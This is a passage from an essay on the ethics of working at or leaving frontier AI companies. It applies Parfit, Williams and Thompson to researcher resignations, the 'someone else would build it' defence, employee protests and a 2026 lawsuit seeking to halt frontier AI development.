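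This answer works less well when an outcome happens all at once, past a threshold. In an election that a party wins by 10,000 votes, one extra vote doesn't cause a small part of the victory. The answer also doesn't cover cases where somebody else would do exactly the same thing. For these, Glover thought an objection based on consequences had to rely on side effects, such as a refusal's influence on other people. He was wary of refusals meant only to keep oneself free of wrongdoing.

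Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit defined the group responsible as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. On this view, if three developers are about to build the same dangerous system, and the harm can be prevented only if all three stop, they cause it together.

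A critic can reply that a group doesn't make decisions and each developer has to decide on its own. If the other two are certain to go ahead, a developer that refuses gives up a great deal and achieves nothing. Parfit's view explains why "someone else would have done it" is a poor defence for the group, but it is less clear what the view requires of one member who can't persuade the others.

Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. A researcher who thinks resigning has one chance in a million of preventing the deaths of eight billion people should value that chance at 8,000 lives. But the same calculation could favour staying if staying has a slightly larger chance of preventing the disaster.

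### Being a cause, being decisive and being to blame

Courts have considered harms that would have happened anyway. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire that a railway was responsible for merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway argued that the other fire might have destroyed the property regardless. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict against the railway, reasoning that its fire could still be a material cause of the damage.

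A person can therefore be a cause of harm even if choosing differently would not have prevented it. Whether they are to blame also depends on what they knew, what else they could have done and whether they had a good enough reason to go ahead.

| Person or company | A cause? | Decisive? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway in the 1920 case | Yes | Perhaps not | Legally liable |
| Hinton, for his work in the 1980s | Yes, of modern AI and so of any harm it does | Probably only for the timing | Hardly, since few people could have foreseen the danger |
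| Researcher who makes a frontier model more capable in 2026 | Yes, to a small degree | Very unlikely | Possibly, since the warnings are public |
| Employee on duty who lets a test continue after an alarm | Yes, if the test leads to harm | Quite possibly | Depends on how clear the alarm was |

Large organisations make blame harder to assign. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also removed the mechanical safety devices of earlier models and told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Operators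 had got used to dismissing frequent, obscure error messages.

Thompson's solution was to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. One person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, so a tester who hid a fault is no less guilty because an executive ignored another one. This approach works reasonably well for OpenAI's handling of the warnings in June and July, where particular people received particular alarms, but badly for a gradual loss of control over the economy, where there might be no such people.

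### Joining to make the leader safer

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job, and Williams thought this advice gave too little weight to George's own convictions.

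Many people at Anthropic defend their work with reasoning like the utilitarian's. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building despite fears of extinction because of commercial pressure and "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The best version of this defence is that someone will build the technology, so it matters who does. If a careful company replaces a careless one at the frontier, its staff have reduced the danger, even though they helped build something dangerous.

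The defence works only if other companies would build powerful AI anyway, few of them would be as careful, and the company doesn't speed up the race too much. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does, and each has an even chance of leading. The total risk is then 16%. If new recruits raise the careful company's chance of leading to 55%, the total falls to 15.6%. But if their work also makes both companies hurry, adding one percentage point to the risk whichever company leads, the total rises to 16.6%.

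One objection is that every new company can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave AGI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Elon Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to existing companies, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. They might all have been sincere, but together they added to the competition that made each of them think a careful developer was necessary.

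Any company can defend its work by saying it is more careful than its rivals, and for one of them this is presumably true. But a founder's confidence is poor evidence of which one, because founders of less careful companies are confident too. Safety practices that outsiders can check are better evidence, as are commitments to stop under stated conditions, if someone outside the company can enforce them. The defence is also stronger for people who mainly work on making models safer than for those who mainly work on making them more capable.

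### What refusals have achieved

Hinton's departure brought the risks of AI to a much wider audience, and later that month he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His departure isn't known to have delayed any model, and Google released its first Gemini models that December.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is a closer test, because he worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable. He announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared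 that pressure to race would force it to.

Coxon challenged the excuse that Hinton had used. Nolan reports that he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or take the opportunity to "call for different conditions". He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such AI, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

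People viewed the post more than 115 million times within days. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and that the obvious difference was this one's reach. The post also prompted colleagues who had stayed to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

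Four days after the post, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic had made a similar call in June and that Altman had suggested in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, so Coxon may not deserve the credit. Amodei gave other reasons for his call. The resignation may have affected the timing or tone of his essay, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. No model is known to have arrived later because Coxon stopped working on pre-training.

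Collective refusals have had clearer effects inside companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the project continued, and Palantir, another technology company, reportedly took over the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman. He was back within days, because the company could not have replaced nearly all of its staff at once.

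The plaintiffs in the November 2026 lawsuit are trying to make a group of companies stop together. They cite company leaders' own warnings as evidence of the danger. Swenson gives examples from Amodei and Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Such statements help to show what executives knew, but they don't show that any one company would prevent a catastrophe by stopping.

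Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and claim that five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and AGI development. The day after they filed the complaint, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had filed a response. The suit is not known to have changed what any of the companies is building.

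If the plaintiffs won, no defendant could argue that another defendant would take its place. The defendants could still point to developers the plaintiffs did not sue, such as Amazon, whose best model was about six months behind in December, and the Chinese maker of Kimi, whose best model was about three months behind. But those developers would have to advance without new models from the five companies to learn from.
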